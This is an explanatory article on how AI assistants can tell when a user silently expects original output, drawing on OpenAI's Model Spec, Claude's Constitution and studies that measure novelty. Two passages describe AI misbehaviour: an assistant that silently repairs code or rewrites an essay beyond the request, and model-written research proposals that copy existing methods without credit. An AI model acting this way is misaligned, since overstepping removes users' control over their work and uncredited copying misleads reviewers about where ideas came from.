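# Training Models to Infer an Unstated Expectation of Originality

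## Requests that expect something new without saying so

A user has an unstated expectation of originality when they expect an AI assistant's output to be new, rather than standard or copied, but don't say so in the request. People who ask for a poem, a name or a research idea often expect something new, while people who ask for a contract clause or a definition usually want the version everyone else uses. The wording may be equally bare in both cases, so the assistant has to use other evidence to tell which kind of request it has received.

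OpenAI (2025) gives an example of a model failing to meet an unstated expectation of originality in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. A user asks what to call a podcast about real estate in Las Vegas and adds "something witty". OpenAI marks the answers "vegas living" and "homes in vegas" as a violation, noting that they are common or cliché ideas. It accepts "Leaving Las Vegas?", "The House Always Wins" and "From the Suburbs to the Strip".

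The user did ask for wit, so one could argue that "homes in vegas" fails a stated requirement and that the model didn't need to infer anything. OpenAI's next example avoids this objection. A user asks for a tweet announcing 40% off all baked goods for Mother's Day and gives no hint about style. OpenAI marks "40% off on baked goods this Mother's Day!" as a violation because it repeats what the user provided. The tweet is short and accurate, does literally what the user asked, and lacks only something the user never mentioned.

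*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic sets out how it wants its Claude models to behave, describes the opposite mistake. A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want radical changes, so an assistant that edits the substance has read the request too liberally.

Each example shows one of two errors an assistant can make. A missed expectation occurs when the user wanted something new and the assistant gave derivative output, meaning output that copies, paraphrases or closely follows existing works or the most common answer. Unwanted originality occurs when the assistant invents or varies something although the user wanted the standard thing. The essay example is a case of unwanted originality if "the standard thing" is read loosely to include the user's own argument, since the assistant added novelty that the user neither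 requested nor hoped for.

Neither company estimates the harm from these errors, so this comparison is rough. When a model misses an expectation of originality, the harm falls mostly on the user and is often small. The podcaster who gets "homes in vegas" asks again. The harm is greater when the user can't see the problem. A doctoral student who asks for a research idea and gets one published three years ago may lose months to it. Unwanted originality tends to do harm later, and to people who never saw the conversation. An inventive variation on a standard indemnity clause can sit in a contract until a dispute, when it hurts both parties. The user could catch it earlier only by knowing the standard clause, and may have asked because they didn't. So a model that is unsure what the user expects should not default to convention for research ideas, and defaulting to originality for contracts would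 be even worse.

### What OpenAI asked of its models

The podcast and the bakery tweet both illustrate a passage headed "Be creative", in which OpenAI asks the assistant to strive for creativity "where appropriate", for example in brainstorming, problem-solving, entertainment and artistic collaboration. The assistant should pleasantly surprise the user by going beyond the obvious, perhaps by finding unexpected connections or combining existing ideas in new ways. Depending on context, it should take some risks instead of always choosing the most predictable option. OpenAI adds that creativity must not compromise truthfulness, clarity or usefulness.

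The mention of existing ideas explains why the podcast names are accepted. One is the title of a 1995 film with a question mark added, another is an old gambling saying, and the new part is the link to real estate. In the example, it doesn't matter whether some other show already uses the name. OpenAI evidently means something weaker than "nobody has ever done this".

OpenAI classes "Be creative" as a guideline, the lowest of its five levels of authority (root, system, developer, user and guideline). Instructions at a higher level override those at a lower one. A user-level default stays in force until a user or developer explicitly overrides it, but contextual cues, background knowledge or the user's history can override a guideline implicitly. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing without mentioning swearing.

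The expectation of originality can also end without the user saying so. Suppose someone has spent an hour filling in a tax return with the assistant, and then asks for a one-line description of their business. On its own, the request looks like one for something catchy, but the context of the tax return rules that out. In OpenAI's bakery example, the user sees several tweets and then asks the assistant to add free shipping on orders over $80. The assistant keeps one of the earlier tweets almost word for word and adds the shipping offer. Within two messages, the user has gone from wanting something fresh to wanting the text mostly unchanged, without stating either wish.

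OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company writes such defaults down. A default is the assistant's best guess when nobody has specified a preference. The assistant sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or how they will use the output. OpenAI wants tone and style to adapt to context, but it wants truthfulness and objectivity to stay fixed unless someone explicitly asks for a change, so that they don't drift unnoticed.

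A passage headed "Avoid overstepping", which OpenAI placed at the user level, balances "Be creative". The assistant should follow explicit instructions and reasonably address implied intent, but go no further. OpenAI's most concrete guidance is that when the assistant transforms a text, such as by translating, annotating or reformatting it, it should change only what the user asked it to change.

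In the accompanying example, a developer wants type annotations added to a short function that finds the smallest number in a list, and wants only the modified code back. The function starts its search from zero, so it returns zero for a list of positive numbers, which is probably a bug. OpenAI wants the assistant to add the annotations and leave the bug in place, and it marks a silent repair as a violation. In a live chat, the assistant should still leave the bug in the code but point it out. A silent repair counts as overstepping, even though most programmers would welcome it, because software may use the output directly and nobody would be there to notice the change.

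"Avoid overstepping" is a user-level passage and "Be creative" is a guideline-level one, so "Avoid overstepping" takes precedence where they conflict. An assistant translating a poem, for example, may not improve the imagery unless the user says so. Most requests are less clear-cut. "Be creative" applies only where creativity is appropriate, and "Avoid overstepping" allows for implied intent, so the assistant has to guess what the user wants before it can tell which passage applies. Someone who pastes in a limerick and writes "make this better" may want the metre repaired or a funnier last line, and the ranking of the passages doesn't help the assistant decide which. At root level, OpenAI tells the assistant to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording, and to make a safe guess or ask if the intent stays unclear.

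### What Anthropic asked of Claude

Askell and colleagues approach the same problem with fewer rules, generally favoring cultivating judgment over strict decision procedures. They accept some loss of predictability so that the model can adapt to situations nobody foresaw. To be helpful, they write, Claude should attend to the user's immediate desires, final goals, "background desiderata", autonomy and wellbeing.

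Immediate desires are the specific outcomes a person wants from an interaction, and Claude should interpret them "neither too literally nor too liberally". The essay example shows an interpretation that is too liberal. As an example of one that is too literal, Askell and colleagues imagine an assistant that gives exactly one word to a user who asks for "a word that means happy", when the user may well want several to choose from.

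Final goals are the motives behind the request. Someone who wants one bug fixed presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it doesn't have to fix them. Anthropic's advice here is close to OpenAI's for a live chat.

Background desiderata are implicit standards that a response should meet but that the user might not mention even if asked to spell out their final goals. For example, a programmer may prefer that Claude not switch to a different programming language.

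None of the examples in this list concerns originality, so placing it takes some interpretation, and it seems to belong in more than one place. For the podcaster, standing out from other real estate shows is close to a final goal, and they would probably say so if asked. Someone who wants a poem for a colleague's retirement party would, if asked, talk about the colleague. They also expect the assistant not to copy the poem from an anthology, but that is too obvious to mention, which makes it a background desideratum. The retirement poem is harder for an assistant because even asking about the user's goals might not reveal the expectation.

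Askell and colleagues ask Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of what a person wants, but warn it against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. An assistant would ignore this warning if it assumed that everyone who asks for a cover letter wants experimental prose.

### Whether the 2025 wording still stands

The Model Spec wording above dates from October 27, 2025, and OpenAI has revised the document at least three times since. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI describes the December 18, 2025 revision as mainly adding principles for users under 18, and the August 18, 2026 revision as covering teenagers, false premises in questions, the limits of a model's capabilities, and the removal of guidance meant for older models. Neither note names a change to creativity or overstepping, though both mention small edits without listing them.

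The revision of October 29, 2026 went further. OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI also retired much of the detailed style guidance and added a subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other contextual evidence to understand what people want. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, likewise reports that most style rules were removed.

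It is unclear whether OpenAI dropped "Be creative" along with the style rules. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the old and new texts and lists "love humanity" and "be curious" among the deletions. In the 2025 text, "Love humanity" was in the section on style, but "Be creative" and "Avoid overstepping" were in the section on doing the best work, so the retirement of the style rules does not by itself show what happened to those two. It is safest to read both as OpenAI's stated policy of October 2025.

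The problem they address still exists. Mowshowitz says guidelines can still give way to context, and he quotes a new passage in which OpenAI faults both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Anthropic had also put "really" in quotation marks nine months earlier. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the new version is that many of its examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The complaint also fits the podcast and bakery examples fairly well, since hardly anyone would defend "homes in vegas".

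### From a written policy to a trained model

A company can publish a policy that its models don't follow. In its account of how it writes the Spec, OpenAI calls the document a target and concedes that training may lag behind it, may accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, and can never cover every situation.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measures how often several OpenAI models comply with the Model Spec. It uses 596 short test conversations, each with a note on what compliance would mean. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. The two models were almost 30 points apart on the part about doing the best work. That part covers factual accuracy and output formats as well as creativity and overstepping, and the paper gives no separate figure for creativity,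 so creativity may account for little of the improvement. GPT-5 Thinking was also both the grader and the model with the highest score. The test averages fewer than three conversations for each of the 225 clauses, so it provides little evidence about any one of them.

To make an assistant, developers first train a model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. The resulting model can continue any text, but it isn't yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well produce five more questions, as an exam paper would.

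Post-training is the further training that turns this model into an assistant. Typically, developers first train it on example conversations with good replies. They then collect preference data, which record which of two or more responses to the same request people or models judged better. They use these data to train a reward model, which takes a request and a response and gives higher scores to the sort of response the judges preferred. During reinforcement learning, the assistant produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some variants train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

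When a judge compares two names for the podcast, "homes in vegas" and "The House Always Wins", and picks the second, the record contains the request, the names and the choice, but not what the podcaster wanted. The judge usually isn't the podcaster, and the judge's own taste can distort the record. After enough comparisons, the reward model will score inventive names highly. Whether it will also score inventive indemnity clauses low depends on whether anyone collected comparisons of them and whether the judges knew the standard wording. Training could therefore make an assistant more inventive or more conventional on every request, without teaching it to tell the two kinds of request apart.

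That leaves three questions. When a user expects something new, what should it be new compared with, and is newness part of what the request means or only something the user would like? How can an assistant infer this expectation from a request and its context? How can developers train a model to infer it, and test whether the model does? Researchers have studied parts of all three questions, mostly for other purposes. Almost nobody has trained or tested the whole inference, so much of the evidence on the last question comes from related abilities, and some of the most direct answers are untried proposals.

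## Original compared with what: definitions and measures

A text is original only compared with something else, and only in some respect. "The House Always Wins" is original compared with the names of other property podcasts, but not compared with other gambling sayings. So before evaluators can check whether an assistant noticed that a user wanted something new, they have to choose a reference set and the level at which the output has to differ from it. The reference set is the works or answers they compare the output with, such as the training data, the published literature, or whatever this user has already seen. The level might be wording, plot, idea or method.

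With both settled, originality becomes a distance:

originality of x = the smallest value of d(x, r) over all works r in the reference set

Here x is the output, and d is the distance between two works at the chosen level. We use the smallest distance because one close match is enough to make the output derivative at that level. For example, a story that resembles almost nothing ever written is still derivative in plot if it retells one obscure novella. The distance required depends on the user.

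### New to whom

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden called an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. If a child works out unaided that the first n odd numbers add up to n squared, the idea is only psychologically creative. The reference set for psychological creativity is everything the person has thought of or come across, and for historical creativity it is everything anyone has.

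Boden was writing about one person, the thinker. With an assistant, an idea can be new to the model or new to the user. "New to the model" means roughly "absent from its training data". "New to the user" depends on what the user has read and heard, which the assistant mostly can't see. A joke from a 1920s newspaper may well be in the training data and is certainly not historically new, but it will be new to nearly everybody who hears it today. Whether it is a good answer to "tell me a joke" depends on which kind of newness the user had in mind, and most users would be content with a joke that is new to them.

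Originality is only one part of psychology's standard definition of creativity, which requires a product to be both novel and useful. The definition has gone by that name since a 2012 article by Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses "appropriateness" instead of usefulness, and splits it into making sense alone and making sense in context.

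People often confuse originality with diversity, surprise, quality or accuracy. Diversity is a property of a set of answers, so a model that recites a different Shakespeare sonnet to each of ten users is diverse even though every answer is copied. If it gave all ten users the same newly written sonnet, that sonnet would be original but the set would not be diverse. Surprise depends on what a reader expected, and a copied passage can surprise anyone who hasn't read it. A bad poem can be new, and so can a factual error. A sentence dating the Battle of Hastings to 1483 would be original compared with most of the literature on the battle, because hardly anyone has written that.

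### Four requests

Someone who asks for a sonnet in Shakespeare's manner wants the conventional fourteen lines, rhyme scheme and Elizabethan phrasing. They also expect the wording, and probably the central comparison, not to appear in any of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. A poem that likens the beloved to a summer's day fails because Shakespeare made that comparison, and a brilliant poem in free verse fails because it isn't a sonnet. The user wants originality in wording and imagery but convention in form and style, so a model that treats originality as a single quantity to turn up or down will get the request wrong whichever way it adjusts it.

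The reference set for a wedding toast is small, consisting of the toasts these guests have heard and the stock ones they would recognize. The stories about the couple should be new to the guests, but the toast should follow the familiar order of thanks, anecdote, and raised glass. Historical novelty hardly matters, since nobody minds if a stranger in another country made the same joke last year, so an assistant doesn't need to search the world's toasts for duplicates.

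A new proof of a known theorem must establish the same statement as earlier proofs, so its novelty lies in the method, and the reference set is the known proofs. Renaming the variables in one of those proofs changes only the wording. The definition is hard to apply here because mathematicians can disagree about whether two arguments are the same, and then there is no agreed distance to calculate.

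A research idea has to be new compared with the published literature in its substance or method, not just its wording. The formula above is weakest for research ideas because it compares the output with one work at a time. An idea that combines half of one paper with half of another differs greatly from each, so it is scored as original. That is often correct, since much good research combines existing ideas, and OpenAI's "Be creative" passage welcomes such combinations. But a proposal that takes everything from two papers and credits neither would also be scored as original.

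### What researchers have measured

Researchers have proposed many measures of novelty in generated text. They look very different, but each is essentially a choice of reference set and level of comparison.

| Measure | Reference set | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unseen word sequences | The model's training data | Wording |
| Similarity of meaning | The model's training data | Content of a passage |
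| Count of distinct answers | The model's other answers to the same request | Whatever a user would find usefully different |
| Conditional word association | The other words in the same answer | Meanings of single words |
| Judgment by expert writers | Whatever the writers have read | A phrase in its context |
| Expert search for sources | Published papers | Method |

No row uses what this particular user has already seen as its reference set, although that is nearly the only reference set that matters for the wedding toast.

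### Word sequences that the training data lack

Researchers measure originality of wording by calculating the share of an output's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that don't appear in the training data. A text copied word for word from that data scores 0. They usually set n to around five, because almost all two-word sequences already appear in the data and almost no ten-word sequences do.

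Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, argue that this share is not enough, because gibberish scores well on it. They combine it with a quality score, using the harmonic mean:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality)

Originality is the share of an output's n-grams that don't appear in the training data, and quality is a grade from another model, GPT-4o, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Novelty is the harmonic mean of the two, so a very high score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other. Suppose a model writes a ten-word line of verse, which contains six overlapping five-word sequences. If three of them don't appear in the training data, originality is 0.5. If the line's quality is 0.8, its novelty is 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / 1.3, or about 0.62, close to the ordinary average of 0.65. The difference is larger when one score is very low. A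 famous line copied exactly has originality 0 and perhaps quality 1, so its novelty is 0, while the ordinary average would be 0.5. A string of nonsense with originality 1 and quality 0.1 has a novelty of 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55.

Looking up n-grams requires the training data, so Padmakumar and colleagues used models whose training data is public: OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters, Pythia with 6.9 and 12 billion, and a post-trained version of the 7-billion OLMo. Each model got 250 prompts for each of three tasks: finishing a children's story, writing a line of poetry to instructions, and solving a practical problem with odd household objects (tool use). The models without post-training scored below the datasets' own reference answers. For the larger OLMo, the gap was 8% on stories, 30% on poetry and 39% on tool use. The story gap is less meaningful because GPT-3.5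 and GPT-4 wrote the reference stories. After post-training, the same OLMo scored well above the poetry references (0.59 against 0.36, counting five-word sequences) but still below the references on tool use.

They then explicitly asked the post-trained model for novelty. In the prompt, they gave their definition of a novel output and asked for something rare and of high quality.

| Task | Unseen five-word sequences, before and after asking | Quality, before and after asking |
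|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.42, then 0.45 | 0.85, then 0.78 |
| Poetry | 0.71, then 0.72 | 0.62, then 0.59 |
| Tool use | 0.56, then 0.52 | 0.62, then 0.55 |

On stories and poetry, the model's output became slightly more original but somewhat lower in quality. On tool use, both originality and quality fell. Padmakumar and colleagues also tried denial prompting, in which they listed the themes and devices of the model's earlier attempts and forbade it to reuse them, with similarly small effects. Inferring an unstated wish for something new is not much use to a model that can't act on it, and OLMo 7B did little to act on that wish even when it was stated.

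That is a small model by current standards. A later version of the paper, *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (ICLR 2026), adds the newer OLMo-2 family and a 32-billion-parameter model. In that version, only some of the models without post-training fall below human text, and OLMo-2 7B is more original than OLMo 7B at the same size. Prompting still has a much smaller effect than using a better model. Outsiders can't run the exact test on the leading commercial models because the companies keep their training data secret.

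### Similarity of meaning

A model can paraphrase its training data without repeating any five-word sequence from it. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares content instead of wording. It uses an embedding, a program that turns a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The novelty of an output is the distance from its list to the nearest list from a training passage. This is the formula from the beginning of the section, with the whole training set as the reference set and the embedding as the measure of distance.

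Comparing every output with every passage would take too long, so they first retrieved the 100 closest passages and then compared those in finer detail. They then divided each similarity score by the typical score of human text that was not in the training data. A result of 1 means the output is as close to the training data as that human text typically is. A higher result means it is closer, and so less novel.

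Davydov and colleagues applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, at 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. When SmolLM continued a human document, it scored about 1. Without a document to continue, both families stayed closer to their training data. Solutions to school mathematics problems were closer to it than answers to trivia questions, as expected, since there are few correct ways to set out a sum. Post-trained SmolLM2 models produced more novel text than the untuned ones, which agrees with Padmakumar and colleagues' findings. Smaller SmolLM2 models were more novel than larger ones, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues found that larger OLMo models scored higher. These results are compatible because most of the gain from size in OLMo came from better quality, which the similarity score leaves out. Davydov and colleagues left larger models to future work, and 1.7 billion parameters is far smaller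 than the models people use as assistants.

### Counting distinct answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) asked each model the same question ten times and counted how many different answers it gave. Two answers counted as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names did not count as different. This count measures functional diversity. The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand, trained a classifier on most of them, and used it to group the models' answers. On held-out pairs, the classifier agreed with human labels 79% of the time (an appendix gives 71%).

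The benchmark has 1,100 requests, 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT and 100 written by the researchers. Out of ten answers to a request, GPT-4o gave 2.9 distinct ones on average, Claude 3 Opus 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.8. The smallest models gave the most, with 6.7 for Llama 3.2 at 1 billion parameters and 5.7 for Gemma 2 at 2 billion. Asked to name a dappled-gray filly, GPT-4o offered Silver Mist, Silvermist twice, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Eight of the researchers answered the same question with Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg.

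Varied answers can still be bad, so Zhang and colleagues also calculated a utility score. It is based on a user who, after each answer, asks for another with probability 0.8. Each answer gets a quality grade from 1 to 10, except that repeats count as zero, and later answers are weighted less because the user may have stopped asking. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score 2.2 out of 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 2.4. Llama's smallest model gave varied answers but scored only 2.8, below GPT-4o's 3.3.

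Like Padmakumar and colleagues, they tried asking for originality directly, but a standing instruction that the model was a producer of unique answers helped only marginally. Leaving the earlier answers in the conversation and requesting a different one each time brought GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly level with the eight humans. One plausible reading is that "be original" is a weak instruction without a stated point of comparison, and that these models did much better once they had the reference set. Denial prompting is some evidence against that reading, though it was tested on a much weaker model and supplied a list of forbidden concepts instead of the answers themselves.

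The count doesn't measure whether any single answer is original, so ten different jokes would get a perfect score even if all of them were copied. Zhang and colleagues also say that their benchmark doesn't establish how much users want diversity. Someone who asks for a roll of an imaginary die clearly wants varied answers, but someone who asks for the best car to buy may prefer the same recommendation every time. All 20 models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores may be a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

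### Word association, with and without a cue

Psychologists use a quick test of divergent thinking in which people name ten nouns as different from one another as they can. The score is the average distance in meaning between the words, and in humans it correlates with other measures of creativity. Several researchers have given this test to language models and reported scores above the human average.

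Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, found the test nearly useless for models. They ran it on 15 models and compared the results with nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database. No model family outscored the random words at any temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Most models also scored higher when told to maximize the test score than when given the ordinary instructions.

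Their replacement, published in January 2026, adds a cue word, and the model must name ten nouns that relate to it but differ from each other. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave fragmentation, diversity, harmony, whole, difference, separation, aggregate, coalition, relationship and inclusion. Nakajima and colleagues first check that a model's words are closer to the cues than random words are, then rank the passing models by the distance between their words. All 15 models passed. Smaller, faster models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku generally ranked higher, while larger ones stayed closer to the cue and varied less.

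That check is easy to pass, since a model only has to beat random words. Among models that pass, the ranking again rewards only distance, which favors those whose words relate loosely to the cue. The ranking also depends on the embedding. Three of the four that the researchers tried gave nearly the same order, but the fourth, BERT, gave an unrelated one. The reference set is only the other words in the list, so a model could give every user the same ten words about unity without lowering its score. The newest models tested, including GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, were released in the first half of 2025.

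### Nonsense counts as new

Random nouns score higher than language models on novelty because nonsense is the easiest way to raise a novelty score that ignores quality. Padmakumar and colleagues saw the same effect when they raised OLMo's temperature. The share of unseen n-grams kept rising, but past a certain point quality fell so much that the combined score for novelty and quality dropped.

Saakyan and colleagues measured how often this occurs in ordinary prose. They took 50 passages of about 400 words from fiction in the *New Yorker*, summarized each, and had a model write a passage of similar length from the summary. OLMo wrote half of these, and OLMo-2, with 32 billion parameters, wrote the other half. Three professional writers from a pool of 26 then read each passage closely and judged phrases that the researchers had marked in advance. A phrase counted as creative only if a writer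 judged that it made sense on its own, made sense in context, and was unusual, surprising or otherwise original. Together with a smaller follow-up on newer models, the study produced 8,618 judgments.

The researchers also calculated how rare each phrase's wording was in the training data. For each word in the phrase, they found the longest run of preceding words that appears in the data and checked how often the word followed that run.

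A phrase one standard deviation rarer than another had about twice the odds (1.96) of being judged creative by a writer. But the writers judged about 91% of the rarest quarter of phrases not creative. This is partly because they judged only 7% of all phrases creative, so even a perfect measure would have mostly uncreative phrases in its top quarter. The low share of creative phrases doesn't explain the opposite error, where creative phrases had common wording. About a quarter of the creative phrases had wording that was more common than average, and 8% were in the most common quarter. One of them was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a reader praised as a picture of a man's emotional distance from his partner. Its words are plain, and its creativity depends on its place in the story.

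In the models' prose, rarer phrases were also less likely to fit their context. For each standard deviation increase in rarity, the odds that a phrase fitted fell by about 16% in OLMo's passages and 38% in OLMo-2's. In the human passages, which came from the *New Yorker*, the odds did not change with rarity.

Four of the writers judged five passages from GPT-5 and five from Claude 4.1. The odds of a phrase counting as creative were about half as high for either model as for humans, a ratio almost the same as for the much weaker OLMo models. One GPT-5 passage described a man who "said the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Rarer wording also tended to fit less well in these models' passages, but the effect was not statistically significant. The sample was only ten passages, the researchers had to estimate rarity without the models' real training data, and the human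 writing came from authors already chosen by one of the hardest magazines to get into.

Saakyan and colleagues also asked GPT-5, two Claude models and two Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, to pick out the phrases that the expert readers had found novel. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the models scored just over 40, against 10 for random guessing. At finding phrases that didn't fit their context, none reached 20. GPT-5's counts of novel phrases also predicted which of two literary imitations other expert writers would prefer, slightly better than an established index of unseen word sequences did. So current models are usable for judging novelty in prose but poor at judging whether the novelty works, which is the judgment needed to distinguish creativity from noise.

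Errors are harder to screen out than gibberish because they read well. To keep them from counting as novelty, Davydov and colleagues included only answers marked correct on a benchmark, but one of their examples of a novel and correct answer is doubtful. The question was what happens if you swallow gum, and the reference answer is that it passes through your digestive system. An untuned SmolLM2's answer, that swallowing gum is not harmful, scored 4.88, far closer to the training data than human text is. The post-trained version's answer, a warning about a blockage, was more misleading but scored 0.51, which counts as highly novel.

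### A reworded copy counts as new

The opposite failure is a coherent text that copies someone else's idea. Checking for unseen n-grams doesn't catch the copying if the model paraphrases, and experts can miss it too. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, specialists in language processing rated research proposals written by a model as more novel than those written by people. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) instead told 13 experts to assume that model-written proposals were plagiarized and to look for the sources.

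The experts examined 50 documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them using Si's published method, four were Si's own showcase examples, and ten were papers from The AI Scientist, a system that automates research from idea to manuscript. The experts gave each a score from 1 (completely original) to 5 (every step of the method corresponds to a step in one or two existing papers). A 4 meant that a large part of the method mixed two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. They then emailed the alleged source papers' authors and lowered the score where an author disagreed.

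The source authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24%. Including cases whose source authors did not reply, the total was 18, or 36%. Two of Si's four showcase proposals were among the confirmed cases. One, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matched a 2023 paper step for step, with a "resonance graph" in place of the paper's weighted adjacency matrix. Si's reviewers had passed it. Both groups were judging novelty, but Si's reviewers compared proposals with work they remembered, while Gupta and Pruthi's experts compared them with work they could find.

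There are reasons to be cautious about the percentages. Experts who are told to expect plagiarism will be inclined to find it, and in four cases a source's author lowered the score by two points or more. No one evaluated human proposals the same way, so we don't know how many would have failed. Many would probably score at least a 3, which means decent similarity to existing methods. A combination of two or three works also counts against a proposal, as a 4, although such a combination can be original. Gupta and Pruthi answer that these documents didn't credit their sources, which is true, but crediting sources has more to do with honesty than with originality.

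The results on automatic detection are firmer. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Given both a proposal and its source, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized the copying 89% of the time. When they had to find the source themselves through an academic search engine, GPT-4o succeeded 69% of the time and Claude 51%. Turnitin, the commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 it received, and OpenScholar, a research tool with an index of 45 million papers, also caught none. Searching the reference set is therefore harder than comparing two texts. Models have become much better at searching since then, as an embarrassing incident at OpenAI soon showed.

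### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems Paul Erdős posed and labels each one open or solved. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that on October 12, 2025, Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke added that GPT-5 had done the same for ten problems "listed as open". Then Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

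Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", a phrase later quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. The Decoder reported that "open" on Bloom's site meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. In Boden's terms, Weil had announced solutions that were new to one well-read mathematician as new in history.

Some of the criticism went too far the other way, blaming the model for a false claim of novelty that people had added. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. Mehtaab Sawhney and Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), say they asked it to search the internet for an existing solution despite the "open" label, and it returned references.

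The earlier solutions were also hard to find. The solution to problem 515 was in a 1984 paper that mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, uses different vocabulary, and proves something more general. The solution to problem 1043 was a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. If a model had written out either argument in modern notation without a reference, the text would have passed every automatic measure described above. Sawhney and Sellke suggest that if several models search hard for an earlier solution and find none, that is decent evidence that nobody has published one.

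AI systems have since solved problems that really were open, though at first these had to be separated from problems that had already been solved. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Tony Feng and 23 colleagues (2026) went through 700 Erdős problems labeled "open" and addressed 13. Five solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is therefore not a success rate for proofs, because it includes solutions found by searching. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) recounts that Problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro proved in January 2026, turned out to be a question from the 2012 Chinese team selection test. The solution to Problem 728 held up as new. A forum member with a record of finding forgotten solutions looked for an earlier one and failed, though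 *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) cautions that nobody can prove an earlier solution doesn't exist. According to Liu, the solution used known methods, so unlike a new proof of an old theorem, it was original in its result rather than its method.

By May 2026 the methods were new as well. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. It used a construction from algebraic number theory that many mathematicians considered worthy of a top journal. This time Bloom was among those who supported the announcement. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and above. According to Liu, Alpöge announced on November 20 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof in Lean, a program that checks every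 step of a proof, and the formalization is reportedly about 17 million lines long.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests whether AI systems can solve such problems on demand. It gave five systems 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. Solutions had to pass Lean, which can establish that a proof is correct but not that nobody found it earlier, so the benchmark still relies on Bloom's knowledge of the literature for its claim to novelty.

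Even the whole published literature may be too small a reference set. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems with Lean certificates for all of them, and their correctness was not the issue. Liu reports that researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work, a question that no search of journals could settle.

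## Whether the expectation is implied, assumed or only preferred

A user who asks for a poem and gets a stock one may be disappointed for either of two reasons. The user may have meant the request to rule out a stock poem, in which case the assistant misunderstood it, or may not have meant that and just disliked the result. This difference affects how firmly an assistant should act on the expectation, and what researchers would have to observe to show that a user had it.

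### How people mean more than they say

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) introduced the word "implicature" for something a speaker means without saying it. In his example, someone asks how a friend is getting on at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker suggests something about the friend's honesty without stating it.

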